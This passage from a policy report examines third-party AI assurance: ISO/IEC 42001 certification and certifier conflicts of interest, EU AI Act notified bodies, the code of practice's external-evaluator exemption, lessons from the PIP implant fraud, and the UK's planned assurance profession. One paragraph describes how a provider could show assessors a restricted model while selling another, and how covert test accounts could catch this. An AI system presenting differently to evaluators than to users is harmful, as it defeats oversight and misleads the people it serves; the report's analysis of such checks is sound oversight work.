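A larger gap is that accreditation is voluntary. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 but does not require them to have their compliance independently checked. A company can therefore buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a firm that no accreditation body has assessed. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

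### Certifiers may not advise their clients

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to sell advice on management systems, because they could end up assessing their own work. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, explains that the ban covers even standards for which the certifier has no accreditation. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016), a certifier should wait two years before certifying a client if it carried out the client's internal audits or if its sister company advised the client. Anyone who worked for the client as a consultant should also stay off its audit for two years.

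ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about AI. The final draft (ISO, 2025) bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under the name "inspection". They may teach public courses and point out weaknesses during an audit, as long as they don't recommend a specific solution. For instance, an auditor could say that nobody seems to be responsible for the incident log, but could not design a new log for the client. The White House accord has no such restrictions.

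Under the clause quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 34.4 Conflicts of Interest*, the auditors who visit a company also can't decide whether it gets the certificate. This helps if an auditor has grown friendly with the client, because the person who does decide has only the written evidence. It does little about the financial conflict of interest, because both people work for the firm that wants to keep the client.

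The financial rules are much weaker. ACCREDIA recognises that clients' fees threaten impartiality, yet it accepts a certifier with a single client if the certifier addresses this threat in its own risk analysis. ACCREDIA then monitors the certifier more closely and examines its balance sheet. Some other fields are far stricter and limit the share of income from one client to 10% or 15%.

ACCREDIA also says that its assessors can read a certifier's accounts but find it "almost impossible" to learn from them whether the firm has sold certain other services to the companies it certifies. Contract staff are another problem. European Accreditation describes certifiers whose freelance auditors mostly also worked as consultants. One national accreditation body had let those certifiers approve clients the freelancers had advised, provided that a different auditor did the audit and the certifier's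 impartiality committee knew about the relationship.

### What the certificate shows about a model

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has put people in charge of AI risks, written procedures for handling them and kept records, some of which an outside auditor has checked. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe, because auditors don't have to test how the model behaves.

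Meeting the standard doesn't show that a company is well managed. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 assurance practitioners and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. One AI auditor said that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with very little work or an enormous amount. A developer that writes a single page on a model's likely effects could pass, and so could one that spends three months assessing them with outside experts.

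Yearly audits, which suit a factory whose procedures change slowly, are also too infrequent for an AI company that might release several models between visits. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The final draft explains that this covers failures of organisation and "is not product liability", so it probably wouldn't compensate someone harmed by a certified company's model.

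Certifiers could use ISO/IEC 42001 as one part of a scheme for certifying AI products, but the scheme would also examine the products themselves. This would require agreed tests and passing scores, which barely exist for frontier models. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before going on sale.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

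The EU's AI Act gives some private assessors a legal role as notified bodies. To become one, a firm applies to an authority in its own country, usually with an accreditation certificate as evidence of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. The national authority then monitors the firm and can suspend or withdraw its status, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts the firm's competence.

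Under Article 31 of the Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use systems it needs for its own operations. They also may not do consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The body must keep enough expertise in-house to judge its subcontractors' work, which addresses the danger the US aviation regulator faced when it delegated so much to Boeing.

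The Act keeps the auditee-pays model, however: a provider can normally choose any notified body, and pays it.

Few AI systems will need a notified body. The 2026 amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
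| Biometric systems for which there are no such standards, or that follow them only in part | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum work | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and the Act's other listed high-risk uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, which is sometimes a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
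| General-purpose models | No notified body; the Commission can evaluate them | The first duties applied in August 2025 |

The rules in the first two rows give providers of biometric systems an incentive to follow harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited those standards, a provider that follows them can do without an outside assessor. If the standards were weak, they would lower the requirements and also let providers skip the assessor, who is the person most likely to notice the problem.

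When a notified body is involved, it reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. It can access the trained model only if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. This restriction protects trade secrets, but assessors of frontier models usually want to start with the model. A certificate for one of the listed high-risk uses can last four years, although the provider must report changes that could affect compliance.

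### When an outside evaluator can't be found

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter asks developers to have their models tested by independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. No government designates them, so developers are the first to judge who qualifies.

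Under the code, a developer doesn't need an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days is the code's example of a proper search. A developer that fails to appoint an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

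The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it weakens their bargaining position. If METR, Apollo and their peers all refused to work for a developer that wanted to control their reports, the developer might say it had searched and found nobody. The Commission could prevent this by asking what terms the developer had offered. It has less influence over companies that never signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025.

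### The PIP breast implants

Notified bodies have a much longer record with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body's approval to sell its breast implants in the EU, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system and the design documents for its implants, which described an approved medical silicone. But PIP was filling most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

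Between November 1998 and November 2008, TÜV's auditors visited the implant maker PIP eight times, and PIP always knew they were coming. The auditors didn't inspect its business records or have any implants examined. Delivery notes and invoices might have revealed that PIP was buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

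TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the law required. The EU's Court of Justice largely accepted the second point in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national law to decide when those people could claim compensation.

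National courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in 2017, but held in another case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. So more than ten years after the fraud came to light, an injured woman's chance of compensation from the assessor depended partly on where she sued.

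The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, turned several of the missing checks into duties:

- The notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.
- During the unannounced visit it must test a sample of devices against the approved design, or watch while the manufacturer tests them.
- The same lead auditor should not normally audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
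- Experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing notified bodies.

Under these rules, fewer firms qualified as notified bodies and manufacturers waited a long time for certificates. In 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 to avoid shortages. Similar delays could occur in AI if its rules became stricter before there were enough assessors.

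The AI Act adopted only some of these reforms. It requires periodic audits but doesn't expressly require surprise ones. An AI provider could imitate PIP by showing its assessor a restricted version of a model and selling another. Surprise checks should be much cheaper for AI than for implants, since an assessor could open an ordinary customer account and run the approved tests on the model customers were getting. If the results differed from those in the file, the assessor could demand an explanation. A provider might recognise the assessor's account, so the assessor would need to buy access under other names.

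### Britain wants an AI assurance profession

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its government has instead tried to improve the assessors. It counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which employs about 12,500 people, but the quality of their services is unclear. Certificates for individual practitioners are little help in judging that quality, because no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

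The UK government considered certifying the people who do the work, the processes they use or the firms that employ them, and chose to begin with people. Certifying a process, such as a test for bias, would make different firms' results more consistent, but it could imply that experts agreed on a method when they didn't. Process certification is also slow. Approval in a comparable scheme for computer security products took six months to a year on average, and an AI test might be out of date by then. Accreditation of firms would require standards that covered their very different services, and few exist.

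Starting with individual auditors makes sense for skills, because their knowledge of statistics or law will stay useful after any particular test is replaced. It does less for independence, because a well-trained auditor with a clean record may still work for a firm that gets half its income from one developer, and only a rule for firms can change that. A professional code could at least give the auditor a reason to refuse an improper instruction, if breaking the code could end their career.

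In June 2026 the government announced an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do the groundwork, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. In its first year it is due to produce:

- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering practitioners
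- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires
- a list of the information that assessors need from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards, on compatibility with other countries' rules and on how the profession should grow.

A certification scheme may follow, probably starting with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, runs the consortium's industry advisory group.

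None of the founding members develops frontier AI, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but some have smaller conflicts. BSI sells AI testing, UKAS accredits certifiers, and BCS offers qualifications that a new profession might need. Adam Leon Smith, one of the independent experts, chairs an international group convened by UKAS. Smith writes that the group promotes ISO/IEC 42001. Excluding these organisations would be a mistake because they know the subject better than almost anyone else. But BSI could stay out of decisions on whether assessors should need a service it sells, and the consortium could publish its members' interests.

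### Credentials for methods that may not last

The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted some form of certification. They agreed that assurance takes technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, a combination that a team is more likely to have than one person. They disagreed about who should award the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted public body in charge, people with other motives could take control of the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which gave this warning, has since joined the UK consortium and could now act on it.

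The methods people learn for a credential can also go out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Someone who had qualified on chatbots would know only a fraction of what evaluating agents requires, but an employer or regulator might not notice because the certificate would be the same.

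New York City law already requires the use of an immature method. Its rules on automated hiring tools require an independent audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Several interviewees thought this a poor measure of risk because it ignores the tool's accuracy. A tool that chose candidates at random would tend to do very well, since every group would have about the same chance of selection. Some interviewees still considered the law a useful start that got companies used to audits. Others feared that weak standards would make assurance a formality and discredit the profession.

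Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives a reason to expect more cases like this. Resaro sells AI assurance, so it gains from demand for better tests, but the problem it describes is real. A medical transcription system might score very well on clean studio recordings and then struggle with accents, background noise and interrupted sentences in a hospital. If a professional exam taught auditors to rely on the studio score, they would all make the same mistake, and their qualification would give it more authority.

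Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, with separate tracks for different specialisms. The certificates could also last for different periods, perhaps one year for testing AI agents and five for risk management. Conduct rules, such as a ban on owning a client's shares, can come first because they don't depend on which test is best.

*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI developers, focuses on overseeing assessors after they qualify. It recommends public registers of assessors, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and published disciplinary decisions. It also recommends that assessors carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. Its most important suggestion may be that professional bodies write into their membership agreements a right to see client information when they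 review an assessor's work. Without that right, an assessor accused of ignoring a serious fault could withhold the evidence as confidential, leaving the disciplinary panel with nothing to examine.
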